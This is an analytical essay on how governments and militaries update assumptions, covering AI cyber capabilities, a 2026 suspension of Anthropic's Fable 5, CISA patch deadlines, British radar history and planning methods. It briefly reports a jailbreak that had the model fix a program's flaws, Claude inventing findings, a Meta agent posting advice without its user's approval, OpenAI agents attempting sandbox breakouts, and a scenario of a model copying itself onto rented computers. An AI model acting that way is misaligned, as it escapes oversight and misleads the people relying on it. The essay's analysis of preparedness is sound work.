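President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including its safety test results and how they protected it from theft. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, since a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Companies did not need permission under the order to release a model.

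President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first released model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month. The repeal was a political decision by an administration that wanted less regulation, so it is poor evidence for or against anchoring. A 2025 California law on frontier models also uses the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and it requires officials to consider each year whether its definitions need updating.

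Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. He had postponed signing an earlier draft in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final order as narrower. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention training compute. It directs agencies to develop a classified set of hacking tests within 60 days, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

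This approach avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because testers can let a model think for as long as an attacker would. However, outsiders cannot see the tests or judge whether they are still hard enough. AISI's published results show how quickly tests can become too easy. Even with the token limit, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time.

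Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also finds that the order leaves several practical questions open, including how agencies would pay for the new work.

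### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. On 12 June, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. The company responded by cutting off every customer.

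The US government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen exposed a few minor, known flaws, and the company found that other public models could identify them too.

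CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* likewise reports that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. It also took the models away from anyone using them to repair software. Officials may have worried about what a better version of the jailbreak could unlock in a model as strong as Mythos. That would have been a reasonable worry, but the letter did not explain it.

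Officials eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June they let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved.

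The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Commerce Department has often used private letters to require licences for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains. With Fable, the department had to treat access to a model over the internet as an export of the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this interpretation because a customer receives only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. The department could reply that rivals can use those answers to train a copy, but its own rules exclude ordinary compiled software, which people can also take apart and copy with enough effort.

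A year earlier, in May 2025, the Trump administration had rescinded a possible alternative, a Biden-era rule that would have added the parameters of advanced models to the official list of controlled exports. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the suspension the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. Officials acted without a law designed for the purpose, and a critic quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says they also had no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

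The government decided and acted very quickly but had not prepared a good way to judge the warning. Acting on a single unconfirmed warning may be right if the possible harm is severe and the action can be reversed quickly. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It accepted, however, that governments should be able to block unsafe models if they follow a clear legal process based on technical facts.

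### Can governments check what developers claim?

Developers know more about their models than any official does, and they have reasons to exaggerate some facts and play down others. A company may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. Whether a government can check a developer's claim depends largely on the kind of claim.

Outsiders have had some success checking what models can do. AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and found a large jump in hacking ability, much as Anthropic had claimed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 flaws in a single evaluation. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's announcement, although both organisations needed its permission to use the model.

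Claims about real attacks are harder to confirm. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for a spying campaign against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company admitted that only a few of the attacks had succeeded and that Claude had sometimes invented findings. Independent researchers complained that Anthropic had not published enough technical detail to check its other claims.

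Safeguards are hard to judge because testers can show that one has failed but not that it will always work. Before Fable's release, the US government, AISI and private testers helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks. The government then suspended the model because of a jailbreak that worked for a narrower range, so it and Anthropic may have disagreed more about which kind of failure mattered than about the facts.

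A correct test result can also go out of date before the next model appears. After its first tests, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A government that examines a model for 30 days before release may learn little about the version customers are using three months later.

American officials have had limited legal means to demand better evidence. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government's standards institute access to new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public. The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious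 risk. It is too early to tell how quickly the Commission would use these powers.

### Discovery, attack and repair

Cyber defence is the clearest test of whether governments have kept up, because people can measure how quickly both attackers and defenders act. Some software flaws let an intruder take control of a computer. When somebody discovers such a flaw, the maker writes a repair called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Attackers can strike at any point in this process. If they find the flaw before the maker does, defenders have no warning, and security specialists call this a zero-day.

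When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old program with the new one, work out what the maker fixed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Suppose they need 30 days to prepare the attack. A hospital that installs the patch on day 20 avoids the attack, and one that installs it on day 43 is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' preparation time to 3 days and both hospitals install the patch on the same days as before, the first is exposed for 17 days and the second for 40.

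The second hospital's speed is realistic. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of those already under attack. They were exposed for much of that time, since attackers were already using these flaws. They had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the list, down from 38 per cent the year before. In a notice sent out with new rules in June, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the list, warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack (CISA (2026)).

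### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Many of the routines that take 43 days were designed for slower opponents. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen argues that cybersecurity has rested for thirty years on three unwritten assumptions: that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive, that identity-checking systems designed for people would also work for whatever came next, and that a person would always be involved in important decisions.

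The first assumption let most organisations leave the most capable attackers out of their plans, because only intelligence services had the resources for sophisticated attacks and those services had few targets. Nguyen thinks that a motivated individual with a frontier model can now do some of what once required an intelligence service. The second assumption fails when an AI agent holds a valid password, since the system can check whether the agent has permission to open a file but not whether its user wanted the file opened. In March 2026 an agent at Meta posted incorrect advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. An employee followed the advice and left sensitive data exposed for nearly two hours.

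The third assumption concerns a protection that nobody designed. Attacks and mistakes used to unfold slowly enough for an analyst to notice something odd and ask about it. Companies are now automating analysts' reviews to save time, often without deciding to give up that protection. Nguyen thinks all three assumptions lapsed because it was nobody's job to re-examine them, not because anyone made a bad decision about them.

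Nguyen's account of how anchoring happens is plausible, and it resembles Levitt and March's point that routines outlast the memory of why people adopted them. But it is difficult to test, because the first condition for anchoring is a default assumption on record, and the assumptions Nguyen describes are by definition unwritten. A researcher would have to infer them from budgets, access rules and repair schedules. Some of Nguyen's figures, such as an 89 per cent yearly rise in operations by attackers using AI, also come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks.

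### How fast is hacking ability growing?

AISI has revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking abilities are improving more readily than most institutions. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon for hacking tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

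Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made separate estimates with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50 per cent success rate, so its results are only roughly comparable with AISI's:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
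| AISI, February 2026, from late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Both organisations found that progress had sped up since 2024. A government that had written a one-year plan around AISI's first estimate would have expected about half as much growth as its second estimate implied. To check whether a single model was responsible for the faster trend, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It does not know whether the two newer models started a faster trend or were an isolated jump.

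AISI's tests are also close to the limit of what they can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those six. AISI uses the token limit partly because models succeed so often without it that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

The results are better evidence of isolated skills than of performance in real attacks. In AISI's longer simulations, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. But these networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. A hospital's security team might notice an intruder at the third step. AISI is building tests with active defences, which should give planners a better idea of how much the extra skill would help an attacker against a defended network.

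### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date within months.

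Security agencies rarely state an assumption about pace so plainly. But these agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months, so nobody can later judge whether their warning was accurate. CyberScoop took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. That would be consistent with the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI has measured for open-weight models.

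The agencies asked organisations to take systems offline if they do not need the internet, install patches faster, replace software that its maker no longer supports, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse how they would respond to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. CyberScoop noted that the advice had hardly changed in decades and that the agencies cited no secret evidence for their timeline.

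Some experts think such warnings exaggerate how much has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that tools that find software flaws automatically tend to favour defenders, because developers can run them before releasing a program. Officials have also long predicted cyber disasters that did not happen. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". The following year, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that no cyberattack had yet amounted to an act of war, and that most were forms of spying, sabotage or subversion.

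Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, accepts that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of the strategic effects people expected. But he thinks the main reason was a shortage of human experts, the constraint AI is most likely to relieve. If he is right, past failed predictions are weak evidence about the next few years. One could accept his explanation and still doubt the timing, since AISI has not yet shown that models can defeat alert defenders.

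The sceptics and the agencies would give an organisation much the same advice, because a hospital that takes six weeks to install an urgent patch was taking an unnecessary risk even before Mythos existed. They disagree about how much a government should spend, and how much ordinary work it should interrupt, to get that hospital to install patches faster.

### From 30 days to three

The American government had already been shortening its patching deadlines for years. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and its latest, of 10 June 2026, updated two earlier ones:

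| Directive | Flaws covered | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Critical flaws in systems that face the internet | 30 days |
| 2019 | Critical flaws in systems that face the internet | 15 days, or 30 for less severe ones |
| 2021 | Flaws that attackers are known to use | Usually 2 weeks, or 6 months for flaws first catalogued before 2021 |
| 2026 | Flaws in internet-facing systems that attackers already use and can exploit automatically | 3 days |
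| 2026 | Similar flaws that attackers cannot exploit automatically and that give only partial control | 2 weeks |
| 2026 | The least serious flaws | The next system update |

Before the 2021 directive, rules ranked flaws by how severe they looked. Attackers never use most flaws, so agencies spent time on repairs that made little difference. The directive's new list directed them to the flaws that attackers were using. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* adds that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

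The 2026 directive responds to a faster threat by speeding up a small part of the work and slowing down much of the rest, which is more careful than cutting every deadline by the same proportion. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1 per cent of flaws would need repair within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next update, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. If attackers could take full control of a system, staff must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

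CISA's directive may still be too demanding for some agencies and too slow for some attacks. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that agencies may lack the information to tell whether attackers can exploit a flaw automatically. The directive also does not cover flaws that have no patch, or those that attackers use before CISA has added them to its list. When no patch exists, agencies will still depend on limiting what an intruder can reach.

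CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new schedule. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4 times in that period. A shorter transition might have done more to increase missed deadlines than to improve safety, since some agencies have few specialists. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its own compulsory new rules, so the change will reach some private companies too.

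Trump's executive order asked for new directives within 30 days, and CISA issued the directive after eight. It had probably been preparing the rules for some time, and it already had the legal power to impose them. The EU took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforceable rules for frontier models, because it had to create both the rules and the power to enforce them.

### Why do defence institutions respond slowly?

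The military has old software too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Richard Danzig (2025), who was secretary of the Navy under President Bill Clinton, argues that American national security officials urgently need to prepare for how AI is changing cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that the Department of Defense was already well aware of AI and did not need a wake-up call, but did need "to get out of bed".

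Danzig blames two habits that seem to conflict. Officials prioritise urgent needs, such as making munitions for Ukraine, and he accepts that these needs are real. They also put off hard changes by pointing to better technology to come. Some reason that a future AI system with general human-level ability will change everything, so there is little point in reorganising around today's models. Both habits leave the department's current software as it is.

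Danzig compares the second habit to the early nuclear age, when some planners thought atomic weapons had made strong conventional forces unnecessary, but later found they still needed them for smaller conflicts. He expects AI to improve quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and doubts that a single system will make everything else obsolete. Models could already find flaws in software when he wrote, so his case for hurrying does not depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

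Danzig thinks the benefit of moving first is large but temporary. Suppose an AI model can find a flaw in a military supply system, whoever runs the model. If the department looks first, it can repair the flaw before anyone exploits it, but an adversary that looks first can hide malicious code in the system and keep it there for a crisis. Six months later both sides will have the model, and the department can no longer gain much by being early. Danzig thinks this holds whether AI ends up helping attackers or defenders more.

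In Danzig's explanation, the delay comes after the warning has been understood, unlike in the Pearl Harbor and Sedan cases. More intelligence about AI would do little to help a department that already believes the warnings but cannot move people and money. His account also fits Allison's view that governments mostly do tomorrow what they are doing today. However, Danzig is an experienced insider relying on his own judgement, and he does not measure how long the department takes to respond or compare it with other large organisations.

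For the military, Trump's June 2026 order gave the department 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of its information systems. It didn't specify how many systems to repair or how quickly. The department could meet the deadline by issuing a memo, whereas a civilian agency under CISA's directive has to show that it fixed particular flaws within three days.

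## Which practices help an organisation revise its assumptions in time?

Danzig complains that the American military believes the warnings but still does not act. Britain's air defences in the 1930s are a more encouraging case. In 1932 a leading politician told the public that nothing could stop bombers, and by the summer of 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a system that could stop enough of them to win the Battle of Britain.

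### How Britain learned to intercept bombers

In his 1932 speech to the House of Commons, *A Fear for the Future*, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". Politicians soon treated the phrase as settled fact. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin used it to argue for an air force as strong as any rival's, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that such a force was futile.

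The RAF's chiefs also believed that the best defence was to bomb the enemy. But their own exercises had already produced evidence that fighters could do more than Baldwin implied. Alexander reports in *‘Despised and Neglected’?* that fighters intercepted half the raids in 1927 and 48 of 57 daytime raids in 1928. In 1931 they intercepted 83 per cent of raids by day and 46 per cent by night. These figures do not show how many bombers would have reached London in a war, because fighters might not have shot down every bomber they intercepted.

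The fighters relied on a system that dated from the German raids of 1917. Observers telephoned their sightings to an operations room, which directed guns and aircraft. Britain nearly lost this system after the war. Jordan notes in *The Air Defence of Great Britain* that in January 1920 the country briefly had no air defence squadron. Governments rebuilt a small force because they worried about France, although a war with France was unlikely. When Germany became the threat, the RAF could adapt a working command system instead of inventing one.

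By then, faster bombers were reducing the warning time. The RAF had placed its main fighter zone 35 miles inland to give fighters on the ground time to take off and climb. A bomber covers that distance in 21 minutes at 100 miles an hour, but in only ten and a half at 200. Fighters were climbing faster too, but in 1933 the commander of the home air defences, Robert Brooke-Popham, warned that ground observers could no longer give enough notice and asked for a review of the ten-year-old scheme. Engineers had tried to hear bombers coming with sound reflectors 200 feet long, with only limited success.

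The Air Ministry set up a scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935. Within a month it was considering Robert Watson-Watt's proposal to detect aircraft by radio, and five days later a demonstration showed that the idea worked. If radar could detect a bomber 70 miles out to sea, the defenders would gain another 21 minutes of warning, even against a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour.

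Progress was uneven after that. IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) calls the first attempt to demonstrate radar's use in air defence, in 1936, "almost disastrous". The RAF also had to learn how to turn radar readings into orders pilots could follow. It began practising at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, in August 1936, before any radar station was available for the trials. Tizard wanted to know how quickly fighters could reach a bomber if controllers learned its rough position ten minutes before it crossed the coast.

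Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* describes how the trials became harder. At first the bombers flew straight along an agreed course, and fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn at will, the fighters were often late and sometimes missed them. By April 1937, controllers had brought fighters within three miles of a bomber in 17 of 20 experiments, even when it changed course, height and speed. Campbell's father helped to organise the trials, so she has a reason to stress their importance. But Purbeck Radar, a radar-history site, also reports that the results convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day.

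Several people had the power to overrule the old view. In 1923 Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF and favoured bombers, proposed 13 fighter squadrons out of 52, and his senior officers persuaded him to accept 17. In 1934 Edward Ellington, who led the RAF by then, saw no need for more than 17. The Cabinet, prompted by the chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, approved a plan with 28. In 1937 ministers gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, partly because they could not afford to match Germany's bomber force. Posen and Rosen are each partly right, since civilians supplied money and pressure, while officers had preserved the necessary skills.

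Britain had about five and a half years between the Tizard committee's first meeting and the Battle of Britain, and needed most of that time. When war nearly broke out over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, recent air defence exercises had gone badly, and the room at Fighter Command's headquarters that combined the radar reports did not take control until November. If war had started in 1938, historians might now cite British air defence as another failure.

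The success was also incomplete. Watson-Watt had predicted in February 1936 that good daytime defences would drive an enemy to attack at night, but the RAF was slow to test night interception. When German bombers switched to night raids, Fighter Command had few effective aircraft to send against them, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*. Chamberlain had also paid for air defence by cutting the proposed funds for the navy by 60 per cent and for the army by half. Alexander thinks a stronger British force in France would have reduced the risk of the French defeat, and without that defeat there would have been no Battle of Britain.

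### How much doubt is enough to act?

In 1935 nobody could be sure that radar would work or that Germany would attack. An organisation in that position needs a way to decide when a doubt is strong enough to justify spending money. A simple rule is to prepare when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the old assumption is wrong, L is the loss that preparing would then avoid, and C is the cost of preparing. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold, p > C/L. If preparing costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 10, the organisation should prepare once its doubt exceeds 10 per cent.

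In the earlier example of three warnings, each official reached a doubt of 14 per cent and closed the file because the assumption was probably sound. By this rule, the first official should already have acted, because 14 per cent of 10 is 1.4, more than the cost of 1. The officials needed to ask whether the doubt was large enough to justify a precaution, instead of whether the assumption was more likely right than wrong.

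Weather forecasters use a similar rule to decide when a frost warning justifies protecting a crop. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) suggests a rule close to this one for military planners, who can rank assumptions by multiplying each one's importance by the chance that it will fail.

The rule leaves out the effects of repeated false alarms. An organisation that acts at 14 per cent will usually prepare unnecessarily, and the chance that five such alarms all prove false is 0.86⁵, or about 47 per cent. Suppose that after several false alarms half the flood crew stops answering the telephone, so preparing avoids a loss of only 5. The threshold then rises to 20 per cent, and a 14 per cent doubt no longer justifies a call-out. Organisations can limit this damage by choosing precautions that people barely notice, such as giving an engineer authority in advance.

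The rule also treats preparing as a single payment. If the town had to pay 1 every year for ten years to avoid one possible loss of 10, it would break even only if the loss were certain. Both p and L are usually guesses, so someone who imagines a large enough disaster can use the rule to justify almost any precaution. An organisation with a limited budget therefore still has to compare threats with one another.

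### Finding assumptions before they fail

Several practices might help an organisation notice and act on a doubt, but only forecasting tournaments have much support from controlled experiments. Organisations have used assumption-based planning, red teams and review dates for years, but mostly without a comparison group. The two planning frameworks for AI described below are proposals from 2026.

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s, when forecasts based on Cold War trends were becoming less useful. Planners apply it to a plan they have already written. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps, which the flood town could follow like this:

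1. List the plan's assumptions, including any that nobody wrote down. The town assumes that the river takes 36 hours to rise.
2. Pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends on them, and vulnerable to plausible events. The 36-hour figure is both, because builders are paving the fields upstream.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption weakening. A flood that arrives within 30 hours would be one.
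4. Take shaping actions to help the assumption stay true, such as limiting the paving.
5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as letting the duty engineer close the road.

Finding the vulnerable assumptions takes some imagination. In one exercise, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 analysts and army officers to suppose they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before deciding what the army should do in it. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations now had a strong military force, showed which changes they thought would matter.

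A signpost has to be clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues retell an example from Peter Schwartz, a former planner at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering an expensive North Sea gas platform that would pay off only if prices stayed high. Its planners worried that better relations with the Soviet Union might open Europe to cheap Soviet gas. They worked out which politicians and economists might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their promotion. Schwartz does not detail how Shell responded when Gorbachev came to power, so the story is better evidence that signposts can work than that Shell profited from them.

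Before 1973, Israel watched for Egypt to acquire long-range aircraft, which served as something like a signpost. But this covered only one way Israel's assumption could fail. Dewar and colleagues recommend several signposts for each assumption because a single one can miss the other ways it could fail.

Planners can also discard the assumption that matters, because they usually shorten a long list by dropping the assumptions they think are least likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues admit that few planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for American troops to leave Europe.

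Planners in the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines have used the method, as have businesses, universities and a water district. Dewar says that in late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. In 1993 he and his colleagues proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful. This is a weak test, because people can find a method useful when it only makes them feel more thorough.

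### Red teams

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan as an opponent or critic would. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that ministers bring in red teams from outside government to challenge the evidence and advice behind emergency plans. An outsider might have asked in 2011 why the pandemic strategy assumed that nobody could slow the virus. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's 2026 assessment of its 23 emergency-response capabilities was the first to be reviewed by a red team.

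A red team that attacks a computer system is fairly easy to judge. When OpenAI had agents try to break out of its test environments, each attempt either succeeded or failed. A red team that criticises a forecast is harder to judge, because it may take years to find out whether the criticism was right, and a good critic can make a sound plan look weak.

Israel's experience suggests that a permanent red team is not enough. The department that Military Intelligence set up after 1973 to challenge its own views did not prevent the surprise of 2023. Colleagues may discount objections from people whose job is to object. Managers also have to respond to the objections. After Exercise Alice, Britain's health department never assigned the agreed actions to anyone. A red team's report can easily be neglected in the same way unless a named official has to answer it by a fixed date.

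### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events by certain dates, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a manager gives a 10 per cent chance that an open-weight model will complete some attack by June, and an analyst gives 40 per cent. If it happens, the manager's penalty is 0.9², or 0.81, and the analyst's is 0.36. If it doesn't, the manager's is 0.01 and the analyst's is 0.16. If they give the same forecasts for many such events and 40 per cent of them happen, the manager's average penalty is 0.33 and the analyst's is 0.24.

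The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to training or to teams, and both made forecasts more accurate. Most of the questions concerned political events within about a year, so the results may not apply to forecasts about new technology. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had excellent records of forecasting political events, but the panel still underestimated AI progress.

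A running forecast also lets people build on earlier estimates instead of starting again, even if none of them is a brilliant forecaster. The three officials could have done this if they had recorded their doubts in the same place. Managers still have to connect the forecast to a decision, and a forecasting tournament can't settle questions that are too vague to score.

### Expiry dates and reviews after events

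An organisation can give an assumption an expiry date, after which someone has to defend it or drop it. This works poorly when renewal is the default, as it was with Britain's Ten Year Rule. It would have been safer to let that assumption lapse unless someone produced new evidence.

Fixed review dates can also delay the response to important events. If an organisation reviews its plan only in January, a near miss in February won't be considered for eleven months. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months, and also after events such as incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how much a system can do on its own.

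Britain did something similar in 1933. After Germany walked out of an international disarmament conference that October, the British government set up a committee to find the gaps in its defences. The committee's report in February 1934 led to the Cabinet decision to buy more fighters. The walkout was a good trigger because it was public and easy to recognise.

Many useful triggers are harder to recognise. If OpenAI had required a review whenever an agent reached the internet, the review could have begun in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the team that noticed the activity would have had to know that it required a review and whom to tell. Anthropic had a different problem with its if-then commitments, because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. An organisation can reduce the risk of missing a change by reviewing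 its plans when it can no longer rule one out, as well as when it has confirmed one.

Reviews pile up when even small changes trigger them. If every software update starts a full review, staff will soon sign the forms without reading them. A short check after each event, with a full review only when the check finds a problem, would take less work, and staff might keep it up for longer.

### Planning around responses instead of scenarios

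Capability-based planning depends less on guessing which threat will arrive. Officials list what they would need to be able to do across many possible crises, then build the abilities that come up most often. British air defence worked partly because it could be used against more than one enemy. The RAF designed its fighter zones against France and later turned them to face Germany.

Mengesha and colleagues propose applying this to AI. Officials can work out, for example, who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown. They can do this without estimating how likely the escape is. The paper covers loss of control, attempts to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The researchers chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For each type of threat, they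 varied three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.

They then listed 65 things a government might need to do. For each scenario, raters judge whether each ability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Raters also score how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

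The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, and the research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that had built most of them could still fail. Coordinating institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, though Mengesha and colleagues call their rankings illustrative. That result would be useful if it held up, because a government could start by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little.

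The choice of scenarios can still distort the plan. American officials built an earlier list of national capabilities from 15 scenarios dating from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, those scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. The method also doesn't help a government decide when to start paying for a capability, so officials would still need signposts or something like the rule about doubt.

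### Plans for slow, steady and fast progress

Xavier's framework starts from the fact that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve. Public bodies should have a plan they can use whether progress slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They would monitor what AI can do and agree in advance on stricter controls that take effect if AI gains certain abilities or certain incidents occur.

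An example with invented numbers shows why such a plan can be attractive. Each figure is the total cost of preparations and damage:

| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current defences | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Prepare fully for the fastest case | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prepare partly now and the rest when a trigger is met | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The staged plan is never the cheapest, but it costs at most 3 more than the best plan for whichever pace occurs. Keeping the current defences could cost 12 more, and preparing fully could cost 8 more. An organisation can make this comparison without assigning a probability to any of the three paces.

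The staged plan's advantage depends on recognising the trigger in time. If the organisation notices fast progress too late and the staged plan costs 18 instead of 10, it would have done better to prepare fully from the start. This is a serious weakness when the fastest progress happens inside companies, in models that the public body can't examine. Xavier drew the framework from official reports and earlier research and says that it has not been tested.

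### Does constant revision waste money?

Military officers have good reason to distrust repeated calls to rethink everything. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, imagine the American armed forces in 2040 after years of experiments with AI. The services have created new units and spent billions, but they have used AI only to perfect the tactics they already liked. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of how much money AI experiments will waste. Jensen and colleagues base it on French radar research between the wars, which did not settle on one approach or produce anything like Britain's radar network.

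The comparison with Britain suggests that experiments are more useful when they test a change in how people work. At Biggin Hill, controllers and pilots practised a new procedure and could see when it failed. They tested it on a small scale, with borrowed aircraft at one airfield, before the RAF relied on it. The British tank enthusiasts had also run exercises, but they explained away the bad results and reorganised the army anyway, which is how the harmful innovations Kuo describes tend to happen.

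Revising an estimate takes much less money and effort than reorganising an institution. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later in December 2025, then earlier in April and November 2026. A government that rebuilt its defences after each change would have paid for three rebuilds and confused its staff. It could have updated its own estimate each time and changed its plans only when the new estimate crossed a threshold it had set beforehand.

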